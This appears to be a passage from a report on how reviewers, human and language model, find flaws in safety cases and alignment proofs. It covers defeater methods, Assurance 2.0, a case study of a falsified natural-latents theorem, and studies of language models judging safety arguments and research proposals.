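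The share of doubts removed is a poor measure of confidence because it depends on who made the list. A team that thinks of three doubts and answers them all scores higher than a team that thinks of thirty and answers 27, even though the second team's system may well be safer.

BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction when it sought certification for its operating system in 2018. The company reports that looking for doubts, as this method requires, appears to make a safety case more honest. But the auditors had also accepted all six safety cases that the company had prepared by other methods between 2010 and 2016, so their acceptance can't show which method finds more faults.

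### One claim and its defeaters

Hawkins works through a claim about an insulin pump: "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". In the safety case, a design document defines the pump and a user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the developers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The hazard log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The argument is that the pump is adequately safe because the developers have dealt with each of them.

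Before developing these three claims any further, the developers look for reasons why this first step might fail.

| Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|
| The pump as manufactured may differ from the design document. | A separate argument covers how qualified engineers wrote and checked the document. |
| Users may modify the pump. | Tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof. |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes. | Users receive training, and auditors check how they use the pump. |
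| The hazard log may be incomplete. | A separate argument covers how the team searched for hazards, and users can report new ones. |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log omits. | The developers add this hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument. |

These answers differ in strength. If the tests are good, they remove the second doubt. The answer to the third is partly a promise to audit how people use the pump, which nobody can do until it is on sale. A reviewer who approves the case before then is trusting the company to carry out the audits and act on them.

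The last doubt also weakens the answer to the one before it. To show that the log is complete, the developers point to a rigorous search by qualified people, but that search missed allergic reactions, a hazard already known from earlier pumps. Adding them to the log fixes the omission but doesn't improve the search. A careful reviewer would ask why the team missed them and what else it might have missed for the same reason. Hawkins's example doesn't include either question.

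In this method, developers repeat the search for doubts each time they break a claim into smaller ones. Hawkins observes that people usually leave this search to reviewers once the case is complete, when the design is expensive to change. He still wants independent reviewers, because they may know of evidence from elsewhere and notice assumptions the developers never wrote down.

Hawkins recommends keeping a record of the answered doubts in a separate view, so that it doesn't obscure the main argument. The record lets reviewers check the answers and see which doubts the developers never considered. It could also reassure them too much, since someone who has just read good answers to five objections may not look for a sixth. Hawkins has not yet tried the method on a complex system.

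### Lists of known defeaters

Finding defeaters takes a lot of work and depends on the analyst's imagination. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to make it more systematic by collecting defeaters that others had already reported. They searched twenty years of literature, added arguments of their own about small drones, and ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently labelled the defeaters and then combined their labels into seven broad categories. Three of them are:

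- **Logical fallacies.** These include the kinds that Greenwell's group used, such as assuming that a flight will succeed because the battery is new.
- **Contextual defeaters.** The system or its surroundings may not be as the argument assumes. A drone's battery will be adequate for a mission *unless* it comes loose, the pilot miscalculates the flight time, or strong wind drains it.
- **Evidence validity defeaters.** The evidence may not cover what it needs to. The engineers may have determined the maximum safe wind speed without testing in turbulent wind, or may have ignored the age of the airframe.

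The contextual group contains faults, human errors, configuration errors, monitoring failures and environmental factors. A reviewer who applies these headings to the insulin pump can quickly find doubts that are not in the table. The pump may be safe unless a nurse enters the wrong dose, an alarm reaches no one, or heat weakens the insulin. Hawkins's developers might well find these doubts later, when they break down the claims about blood sugar, but the headings make them harder to forget.

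A list can also produce false alarms. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. The gambler's fallacy is normally the belief that past chance events change the odds of future ones, for example that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. A hundred good flights, however, are evidence about the drone's failure rate. If the drone failed on 3% of flights and the flights were independent, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). A hundred flights are far too few to support a failure rate of one in a million, but a reviewer who dismissed the argument as a fallacy would discard useful evidence.

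Six arguments are also a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues say that relying on published cases may reinforce familiar patterns and miss new risks. They applied the taxonomy to their own drone safety case, which shows that it is usable. To show that it helps reviewers find more faults, they would need to compare reviewers who used it with reviewers who did not.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) combine the search for defeaters, or doubts about an argument, with Rushby's preference for deductive reasoning. They keep the usual positive argument and attach the doubts to it. Eliminative arguments instead start from the doubts and try to refute them, which *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* calls a "contrary approach". That paper also explains how to record doubts about doubts, so that later reviewers can see why the developers dismissed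 an objection.

Suppose a safety case relies on random tests. The developers claim that the testing is sound because the test procedure is sound, the software they tested is the software they will use, and the *test oracle*, which decides whether a test result is correct, is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a side condition that nothing else could make the testing unsound, and the developers would have to support it with separate evidence. If they can't do so yet, the software that manages the case can insert a claim meaning "something is missing here", which stays visibly unsupported until someone deals with it.

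The GSN standard, by contrast, describes safety arguments as generally inductive, so someone can always think of another undercutting defeater, and it advises reviewers not to chase "an unattainable deductive argument". In practice this may differ less from Bloomfield and Rushby's approach than it seems, because a reviewer who doubts their side condition is looking for the same undercutting defeaters. Their approach does have the advantage of writing the side condition down, which gives the reviewer a specific statement to challenge.

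They also want reviewers to ask whether the evidence could tell a true claim from a false one. Suppose that the evidence for the oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of the software, and that the requirements have changed a little since then. It would probably have worked well on the old version whether or not it can handle the new requirements. To measure how much evidence *e* supports a claim *c*, they suggest a formula by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

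[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the oracle is sound and puts both probabilities at 0.9. The measure is then 0, and the reviewer is still 80% sure after seeing the evidence. Anyone who asked only for that final figure might mistake it for strong support. Now suppose the developers test the oracle on the changed requirements, and a sound oracle would pass with probability 0.9 but an unsound one with probability only 0.1. If the oracle passes, the measure is 0.8 and the reviewer's confidence rises to about 97%.

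Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to make people consider the opposite claim.

The same formula applies to a reviewer's approval, which is also evidence. In the earlier example, reviewers using format A approved 80% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones, which gives 0.33. Reviewers using format B approved 60% and 20%, which gives 0.5. Both groups were equally good at telling flawed arguments from sound ones, but the format B group was more suspicious, so its approvals are stronger evidence and its objections are correspondingly weaker evidence.

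Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for accepting a case is *indefeasibility*, which means that the developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain if the developers have examined and consciously accepted them. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) keeps this goal and approaches it from four perspectives, including logical soundness and probability. A reviewer can check whether the developers answered the doubts they listed, but it is much harder to judge whether the list omits a serious one. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, failed because it missed the main dangers.

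One suggested way to find missing doubts is to write a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is not safe. Its author is looking for faults, so confirmation bias should lead them towards evidence that the team arguing for safety overlooked.

### Reviewing in stages

Other methods leave the document as it is and tell the reviewer what to do with it. The GSN standard contains a procedure by Tim Kelly, one of the notation's main developers. According to the standard, reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find out what the argument is, and they then spend several rounds commenting on presentation. Kelly's procedure puts the easier checks first:

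1. Understand the argument. If it is in prose, the reviewer marks claims, assumptions and evidence in different colours, and may redraw it in GSN as a test of having understood it.
2. Check its form. The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, claims without support, and evidence with no clear purpose.
3. Check that it states enough. If the reason for a step or the meaning of a term is unclear, the reviewer asks for it before going on.
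4. Criticise it, by asking whether the premises together are strong enough for the conclusion.

The reviewer then audits the evidence. If the argument relies on every hazard being marked as closed in the hazard log, the reviewer checks the log. The reviewer could also discover at this stage that "closed" only means that someone has finished the paperwork.

The standard lists six things to consider when criticising an argument. Holloway's control system, with hazards H1, H2 and H3, illustrates them.

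| Aspect | A question about the control system |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the argument deal with hazards that occur together? |
| Dependency | Do the fault trees for H2 and H3 rely on the same model, which might be wrong? |
| Definition | Is the system safe only in conditions much narrower than those of normal use? |
| Directness | Do process records show how well the protection systems work, or only how people built them? |
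| Relevance | Did the engineers verify the current version of the software? |
| Robustness | Is the probability of H2 far below the limit, or only just below it? |

Reviewers who use these headings can also give more useful feedback. An author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

The order saves effort, because there is no point in criticising an argument that nobody can follow. But the reviewer starts looking for serious faults only after spending a long time making sense of the author's reasoning, and by then may have come to see the system as the author does.

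In Holloway and Wasson's method, the assessor isolates one step of the argument at a time and asks whether its form is proper, whether its premises are acceptable, whether its reasoning is acceptable, and whether accepting its conclusion is justified. If a premise has its own supporting argument elsewhere, the assessor temporarily assumes that the premise is true. After checking every step, the assessor traces each failure upwards to see which other conclusions depended on the failed step.

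One format requires the author to write the warrant, the reasoning that justifies each step, on a separate line, which exposes some bad inferences. For example, an author might argue that Joe must be an excellent baseball player because his team is excellent. Readers may miss the error in ordinary prose, but in this format the only warrant the author can write is the assumption that what is true of a team is true of each player.

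The answer to the last of the four questions depends on how much confidence the decision needs. For example, if someone picks a whole number from 1 to 20, it is more likely than not that the number is below 12, but it is not beyond reasonable doubt. To decide whether a step gives enough confidence, the assessor can try to think of plausible defeaters.

Holloway and Wasson worded every question so that "yes" is the good answer. That makes the results easy to read, but a reviewer who tends to accept what they read as correct will also tend to say yes. They chose questions over a list of criteria partly because they suspected that criteria would encourage people to tick boxes, though they admit they had no evidence for this. They also do not claim that anyone had used the method on a real project in the form they describe.

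### Questions that need the document

Reviewers who only have to comment on a document can approve it without understanding it. David Parnas and David Weiss, two software engineers, proposed a way around this problem in *Active Design Reviews* (1985). In an active design review, the designers give each reviewer questions that the reviewer can answer only by using the document. The questions cover the part the reviewer knows most about, and the designers then go through the answers with the reviewer.

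The question "Is the hazard log complete?" encourages a reviewer of the insulin pump to answer yes. Asking the reviewer to name three ways in which earlier pumps have harmed patients, and to find the claim that deals with each, would probably have turned up the allergic reactions. Asking a reviewer of the robot-arm theorem to describe one policy that is both obedient and diligent would have exposed the theorem's flaw.

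Making reviewers produce something is not enough to make them look for faults. In the second capture-the-flag experiment, people had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, but this did not measurably help them. A better instruction would have been "Draw a losing path that obeys the specification".

In a controlled experiment reported in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students inspected requirements documents with known faults. Some students used no set method, some used a general checklist, and some used a scenario, which is a set of questions aimed at one class of fault. The students with scenarios found more faults than the others, while those with checklists did no better than those with no method. The students with scenarios did better on the faults their scenarios covered and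 no worse on the rest.

Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the comparison in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no advantage for scenarios. In both experiments, meetings after the individual reviews did not raise the number of faults found. Specific questions may help, but the effect is not dependable enough to assume that it carries over from software requirements to safety cases. The result for checklists suggests that giving reviewers only a taxonomy of defeaters may not be enough.

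In *perspective-based reading*, a related technique, each reviewer reads as a particular user of the document, such as a tester or a designer. For the pump, one reviewer might read as a nurse and another as the engineer who maintains it. If they look for different things, they should find more faults between them than two people who read the same way.

### Criticism of safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues make several of these criticisms of the safety cases that researchers have proposed for advanced AI. They mainly object that most of these cases concern only the decision to deploy a finished system, which counts as safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because none crashed during testing. An AI safety case of the same kind would also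 cover choices about training data and model design.

When a safety case argues that a system is safe because tests found nothing, the strength of the argument depends on the tests. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a reviewer has to ask how likely the tests would have been to find nothing if the system were dangerous. The reviewer can't answer that if the safety case reports only the results.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised AI safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects", and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, which developers collect as they go. They read his objection as a version of the old complaint about "paper safety", and think current proposals could have the same problem.

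Feakins and colleagues are also sceptical of an influential proposal to review AI safety cases alongside *risk cases*, which argue that a system is dangerous. They object that the British Ministry of Defence and others have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history doesn't settle whether an opposing argument would help reviewers, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend countercases, which are very similar. An experiment could give one group of reviewers a set of sound and flawed safety cases, and another group the same cases with an opposing argument attached to each. It would need to count false alarms as well as correctly identified flaws, because a persuasive risk case could also turn reviewers against a safe system.

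## An alignment theorem whose flaw careful readers missed

On 21 August 2025 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem with a complete proof. About eight weeks later, two readers showed with a counterexample that the theorem was false. They had worked through the proof and believed it, so they first blamed their software when the counterexample turned up. Because the discussion was public, we can follow it closely.

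### What the theorem claimed

The theorem is about natural latents, the shared summaries that came up earlier in connection with Lean. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, want to know when one mind's internal concepts are sure to translate into another's, for instance an AI's into a human's. One of their examples is a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas, and let Λ be its temperature. Λ is a *latent*, a variable in someone's model that they don't observe directly. It approximately satisfies three conditions:

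- mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂;
- redundancy in X₁: for someone who knows X₁, X₂ contains no further information about Λ;
- redundancy in X₂: for someone who knows X₂, X₁ contains no further information about Λ.

To measure how far a condition is from holding exactly, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

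D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is zero if P and Q are identical. It is large if Q gives a very low probability to something that is common under P. For the redundancy conditions, P is the true joint distribution and Q is a version in which Λ depends on only one of the two chunks. Writing X for the pair, the errors are

e₁ = D(P[X, Λ] ‖ P[X] P[Λ|X₁])  and  e₂ = D(P[X, Λ] ‖ P[X] P[Λ|X₂]).

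*Resampling* means replacing Λ with Λ′, a new draw from the distribution P[Λ|X₂]. Λ′ depends only on X₂, so it satisfies redundancy in X₂ exactly. It should also approximately satisfy redundancy in X₁, since X₁ and X₂ contain nearly the same information about Λ. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed to prove this by bounding the new error at 9 times the larger of e₁ and e₂. If e₁ and e₂ are both at most 0.001, for example, the new error would be at most 0.009.

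Wentworth and Lorell needed the resampling theorem to prove a bigger result. The three conditions allow latents that are partly random. For example, the temperature combined with an independent coin flip still satisfies them, although nobody could work out the coin flip from the gas. A *deterministic* natural latent has to be almost fully determined by each chunk alone, which gives much cleaner guarantees about translation. In April 2025 they had offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture described earlier, that if a latent of the looser kind exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. The day after the resampling theorem, they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which starts by resampling. They expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward", and planned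 to largely abandon the looser kind.

### The proof

The argument has three steps. Here ε is the larger of e₁ and e₂.

1. Shrink the errors. Replace Λ with a variable Γ that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a fixed blank value. Every error becomes exactly p times what it was, both before and after resampling, so the ratios between errors don't change. Any counterexample could therefore be turned into one with errors as small as we like, and it is enough to prove the theorem for arbitrarily small errors.
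2. Approximate. When P and Q are close, D(P ‖ Q) is approximately 2 Σ (√P − √Q)². Apart from the factor 2, this is an ordinary squared distance between two lists of square roots.
3. Use geometry. The distance that matters is no longer than a path of three hops, each at most √(ε/2) long on average. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

Step 1 and the geometry in step 3 are correct, and the approximation in step 2 is standard. The mistake is assuming that step 1 creates the conditions under which the approximation works.

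To derive the approximation, Wentworth and Lorell write δ for √P − √Q and expand the logarithm. Each outcome then contributes

2√P δ + δ² + (2/3) δ³/√P + …

The proof keeps the first two terms and writes the rest as o(δ³), a remainder that is supposed to be negligible when δ is small. But the third term is divided by √P, and later terms by higher powers of it, so δ has to be small compared with √P. For every outcome except the blank one, Step 1 multiplies both P and Q by p, which shrinks √P and δ by the same factor, √p, and leaves δ/√P unchanged.

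Numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that an event has probability z under P and 0.01z under Q, and let z shrink.

| z | True divergence | Approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.167 | 2.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.00362 | 0.00162 | 2.23 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000362 | 0.00000162 | 2.23 |

Both columns go to zero, but the true divergence remains about 2.2 times the approximation. For an event with probability 0.1 under P and 0.09 under Q, the ratio is only 1.02, because the two probabilities differ by just a tenth. A larger constant in the theorem wouldn't repair the step, because the ratio has no upper limit. If Q gives the event a probability of 10⁻¹⁰z, for example, the ratio is about 11.

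In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Jeremy Gillen, one of the two readers, pointed out that the third-order term contains a factor that doesn't vanish as z goes to zero. The first reply was that the whole term is also multiplied by P, which does vanish, so the flaw might not be fatal. The third-order term does vanish, but the terms kept in the approximation vanish at the same rate. In the table, the third-order term is 0.486z and the approximation is 1.62z, so the neglected term is 30% as large as the approximation however small z gets. After rechecking the code and algebra, the authors accepted the objection.

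### A counterexample with two thermometers

A small counterexample shows that the theorem is false, which the invalid step alone doesn't, since a theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong. Two thermometers, X₁ and X₂, each read "hot" or "cold". About half the time both read hot, and about half the time both read cold. With a tiny probability η, X₁ reads cold while X₂ reads hot, and the reverse never happens. The latent Λ is a lamp connected to X₁. If X₁ reads hot, a fair coin decides whether the lamp comes on, and if X₁ reads cold, the lamp stays off.

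The lamp depends only on X₁, so e₁ is zero. Someone who sees only X₂ mispredicts the lamp only in the rare case, so e₂ is about 0.69η. Resampling connects the lamp to X₂ instead. In the rare case, X₁ then reads cold and the lamp comes on half the time. Someone who sees X₁ reading cold expects the lamp to be on with a probability of only about η, and the KL divergence contains the logarithm of that tiny probability.

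| η | Larger original error | Error after resampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 |
| one in a million | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
| one in a billion | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.7 |

The theorem allows a ratio of 9 at most. Here each thousandfold cut in η adds about 5, without limit. (The theorem also requires every combination of values to have some positive probability. Giving the impossible combinations a probability far below η satisfies this and barely changes the ratios.)

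The counterexamples in the comments are more complicated but break the bound in a similar way. Gillen's first had a ratio above 10. The authors then modified his code, set two of the probabilities to 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹, and found that raising a third parameter kept increasing the ratio. In a version that soon followed, the ratio goes to infinity, so no looser bound of the same form could be true.

### How two readers found it

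Gillen had read the post soon after it appeared and commented that the first step felt "like magic". He was suspicious of it because he had no intuition for why it worked, but everything else made sense to him. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell had already worked out the approximation for small errors when they thought of the scaling trick, so "it was just a matter of connecting the pieces together". The error was in how they connected the two, so Gillen's suspicion was nearly right, but a reader who checked the first step by itself would have found nothing wrong with it.

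Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had meant to try for the bounty. It closed just before they began, so they decided to study the published proof and try to improve its constant. Before trying to prove a tighter bound, they looked for numerical evidence that one existed. Instead, they found a case that violated the bound of 9.

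One of them was "totally convinced" that the counterexample was a numerical error and spent a full day trying to trace it in the code. They had already checked the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. The suspicion was reasonable because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, and they had run into occasional errors of this sort before. They recalculated with sympy, a program that can keep as many digits as the user asks for, and the counterexample was still there. They then went back and found the bad step, after about 20 hours of work on the proof. They spent several more days making sure. Sympy had a bug that sometimes lost precision without warning, and they later switched to Mathematica.

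Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples, with nearly all of the probability on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. Both pairs therefore had evidence against the theorem but trusted the proof. This looks like confirmation bias, though an unbiased person might have done the same, since a proof that several people have checked is usually better evidence than a strange number from a program. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell, Gillen and Harwood then tested whether the counterexample was a rounding error by recomputing the ratio with more digits. If the ratio had fallen back below 9, they would have been right to ignore the counterexample.

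Shared code also cleared up a smaller confusion. One of the new examples supposedly had a ratio above 9.77, but the authors got about 3.4 when they ran it. The larger figure came from dividing by the largest of the original errors, and the smaller one from dividing by their sum.

### Repairs

At one point the authors thought it more than 80% likely that they had "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". *Natural Latents* was less affected than that suggests, because its main theorems assume deterministic latents from the start. But its online version had presented this assumption as no loss of generality, and now includes a note that the proof supporting that claim has a fatal flaw.

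The first repair kept the KL divergence but changed one of the distributions it compared. Suppose we force the original distribution P to satisfy one redundancy condition, then force the result to satisfy the other, and call the final distribution R. With some help from a language model, the authors proved that D(P ‖ R) is at most e₁ + e₂. The failed theorem had used the resampled distribution in place of P. KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. In the thermometer example, the lamp never comes on in the rare case under P, so the tiny probability that R gives to seeing it on adds nothing to the divergence. After resampling, the lamp comes on half the time in that case, and the divergence can grow without limit.

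On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a replacement for the resampling theorem itself, using a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q.

M always gives an outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2. The square root of JS is also a true distance, which means that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The path argument in step 3 therefore works immediately, with no need for steps 1 and 2. If a and b are the original redundancy errors, and Lorell resamples from the variable with error a, the new error is at most

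(2√a + √b)².

When a and b are equal, this is 9 times either of them, the same constant as before. The theorem also covers mediation, which the old one did not. In the thermometer example, resampling now multiplies the error by about 1.8, no matter how small η is.

Lorell was not sure that the Jensen–Shannon divergence was the right measure. He called it somewhat ad hoc compared with KL, and wanted a better reason for choosing it than that the proof worked. One commenter had an AI model write a program to search for counterexamples to the new theorem, and it found none. This result adds little to the proof, because the program treated every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰ and so could not have examined anything as extreme as the authors' example against the old theorem.

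### What numerical searches showed in 2026

The new theorem used a different measure, so the bounty question was open again. Harwood and Gillen tried to answer it for the KL version, and again started with numerical tests. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood notes that two kinds of deterministic latent are always available: a constant, whose error equals the information that X and Y (his names for X₁ and X₂) share, and a copy of one variable, whose error equals the uncertainty that remains about that variable once the other is known. In a family of tests with two-valued variables, the best deterministic latent the computer found was hardly better than the better of these two, and its total error never appeared to be more than about twice that of the best random latent.

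This suggested proving the conjecture by showing that no latent could do much better than a constant or a copy. After they published the idea in January 2026, a reader pointed out that it could not work in general. Let X and Y each be a string of 2k coin flips, with the first k flips the same in both and the rest independent. The shared flips are a natural latent with zero error, but a constant or a copy has an error of k bits. Such a case cannot occur with variables that take only two values, so no search over them could have found it.

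The reader's example didn't count against the conjecture, because the perfect latent in it is deterministic. To test the conjecture, Harwood and Gillen had searched for the worst ratio between the best deterministic error and the best random one. They found about 1.82 for two-valued variables and 1.79 for three-valued ones. The program also gave a few higher values for the three-valued case, but only because it had got stuck before finding the best latent. They thought the conjecture was probably true and guessed that an automated prover might settle it in a year or two.

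Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell posted the machine-checked proof described earlier. The ratio is bounded, as the numerical searches had suggested, but its maximum is higher than they had indicated. People working on the new proof soon found that the worst ratio is above 1.9. A numerical search can refute a bound with one example, but the largest ratio it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The resampling theorem for KL divergence remains false, and the new proof does not use it.

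### How the presentation helped and hindered

One case can't show which features of the writing caused readers to miss the flaw, so what follows is inference. The most obvious candidate is the phrase "arbitrarily small". Wentworth and Lorell proved that they could make the errors arbitrarily small, but they needed differences that were small relative to the probabilities. The phrase could describe both, so a reader could go from one step to the next without noticing a gap. If Wentworth and Lorell had stated the condition as "δ/√P is close to zero for every outcome", someone would have had to say why it held. Numbered steps might have forced this, if the condition had been one of them.

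The assumptions contained another clue. The proof assumes that every probability is positive, and a footnote says this assumption is needed in only one place, to rule out infinite divergences. But step 2 uses it again, to argue that KL divergence is smooth enough to approximate. A reader who compared the two passages might have questioned its use in step 2, where it isn't enough because positive probabilities can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

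The plot showed the largest resampled error that a numerical search could find for each value of e₁ + e₂. At its steepest, the ratio between the two was about 4 (0.02 to 0.005). *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* gives 9/2 as the proof's limit on this ratio, so the numbers seemed to support the theorem closely. But 9/2 is the limit only if the two errors are equal. In general, the geometry allows 5, and the theorem as stated allows 9.

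The plot also made the worst ratios hard to see. By step 1, any ratio that occurs at one size of error also occurs at every smaller size, so the worst ratios are next to the origin, where an ordinary scale squeezes them into a dot. The thermometer example breaks the bound only when its original error is below about two millionths. Plotting the ratio itself against the logarithm of the error might have made the violation visible, though the authors might still have taken it for noise.

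Other choices made the flaw easier to find. The theorem gave a specific constant. If it had stated only that the new error is "of order ε", a ratio of 10 would not have contradicted it, and Gillen and Harwood would have had no reason to spend a day on it. The post also said that the constant could probably be reduced to 4 and where to look for the improvement, and this is the kind of work that led them to do the numerical calculations. Because the resampling step had its own post, with a short statement about three variables, a program could test it without the rest of the argument.

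The comments and the shared code helped mainly after the flaw was found. They let the authors rerun the counterexample, object to the diagnosis, withdraw the objection and strengthen the example in one thread. They had not helped during the previous eight weeks, although the comment section was open and anyone could check the proof.

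## AI reviewers and arguments written by AI

Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours on a short proof before they found its flaw. A language model can review a proof like that in minutes, but anyone who uses one as a reviewer needs to know which flaws it misses. Models also write arguments much faster than people can check them. When a model is the author, its arguments need to be ones that a person, or at least a weaker model, can check.

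### Reviewing safety cases

*LLMs as Judges* tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on Tim Kelly's four-stage review procedure. The models reviewed structured-text versions of four published GSN arguments, one stage at a time. The arguments included safety cases for part of Baidu's self-driving software and for a pump that delivers pain relief. Some prompts only described the stage. Others also set out steps to follow, such as listing every label before looking for duplicates, and a third kind added an example of a review by a person. The researchers ran each combination of model, argument, stage and prompt type five times, which produced 960 reviews.

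Nobody had a list of the flaws in these cases, so *LLMs as Judges* contains no hit rates. One of the researchers instead rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. These are the averages over all models and stages:

| Quality of the review | Plain prompt | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Coherent (free of invented content) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
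| Useful | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The steps made the reviews far more specific but hardly more accurate, and the example added almost nothing. The extra detail is a risk because a reader can easily dismiss a vague review but may believe a detailed one that is partly wrong. The rater could probably tell which prompts had set out steps, since those prompts asked for a distinctive notation.

The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two different claims, that the design mitigates overinfusion and that it mitigates underinfusion. Only the second had any support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that nothing supported the first and suggested adding test results, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both lacked support. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in this case in one run, but across the experiment the models reliably found only about half of the duplicates, though a few lines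 of ordinary code would find them all. The models also overlooked some claims that were explicitly marked as undeveloped, and criticised supporting documents they had not been given.

When the models tried to defeat an argument, some of their objections raised reasonable concerns without showing that there was a flaw. For the Baidu case, DeepSeek-R1 objected that one set of testing logs supported two claims, one about design and one about operation, and might not cover both adequately. Someone would have to read the logs to find out whether they do.

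The models also gave each case an overall score, and they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement, so it understates how close the scores were. Still, a developer would have learned very little about the quality of a safety case from one model's score. *LLMs as Judges* concludes that people still need to refine such reviews. All four models are now well behind the best, so their specific mistakes matter less than the method, but the method wouldn't show how many flaws a newer model misses either.

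### Judging proposals that have no answer key

Newer models are much better at many things, but not obviously at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. The proposals are plans for experiments, not formal safety arguments, but reviewing a formal alignment proposal involves some of the same judgement, because a reviewer who has checked the theorem still has to decide whether it would matter for a real system.

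Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion matched it an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, but only 48% at low reasoning effort. No other model did clearly better than guessing.

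The lowest score, about 41%, could still be the result of guessing, because there were only 92 pairs. A model with a low score could also be judging well, because the answer key records the researchers' preferences rather than experimental results, and the researchers could be wrong where the model disagrees with them.

The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The researchers had 90 minutes for each group of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, and then an hour for discussion. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time for anyone to form a considered opinion. The models had no discussion stage, so the 77% is for people who had discussed the proposals, while the 60% is for a model working alone.

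Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences that someone held with strong confidence, but 49% of the time across all confidence levels. Discussion apparently helped the researchers recognise which of their judgements were reliable more than it helped them agree.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Better writing might therefore have prevented up to about a quarter of the disagreements. Two more common causes, which no change of format would settle, were different expectations about how an experiment would turn out (23%) and different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

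### What changes a model's verdict

A model's preference between two documents can depend on their order, which should be irrelevant. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that a model assigned to its preference moved by up to 25 percentage points. They dealt with this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, and anyone who uses a model to compare arguments can do the same.

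The models also focused too much on the question that each proposal was meant to answer. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, were not to focus on this. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' explanations suggest that they still based their choice on it 42% of the time. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. This is only about three more correct answers, since there were 18 such pairs, but it suggests that withholding misleading context from a model may work better than telling the model to ignore it.

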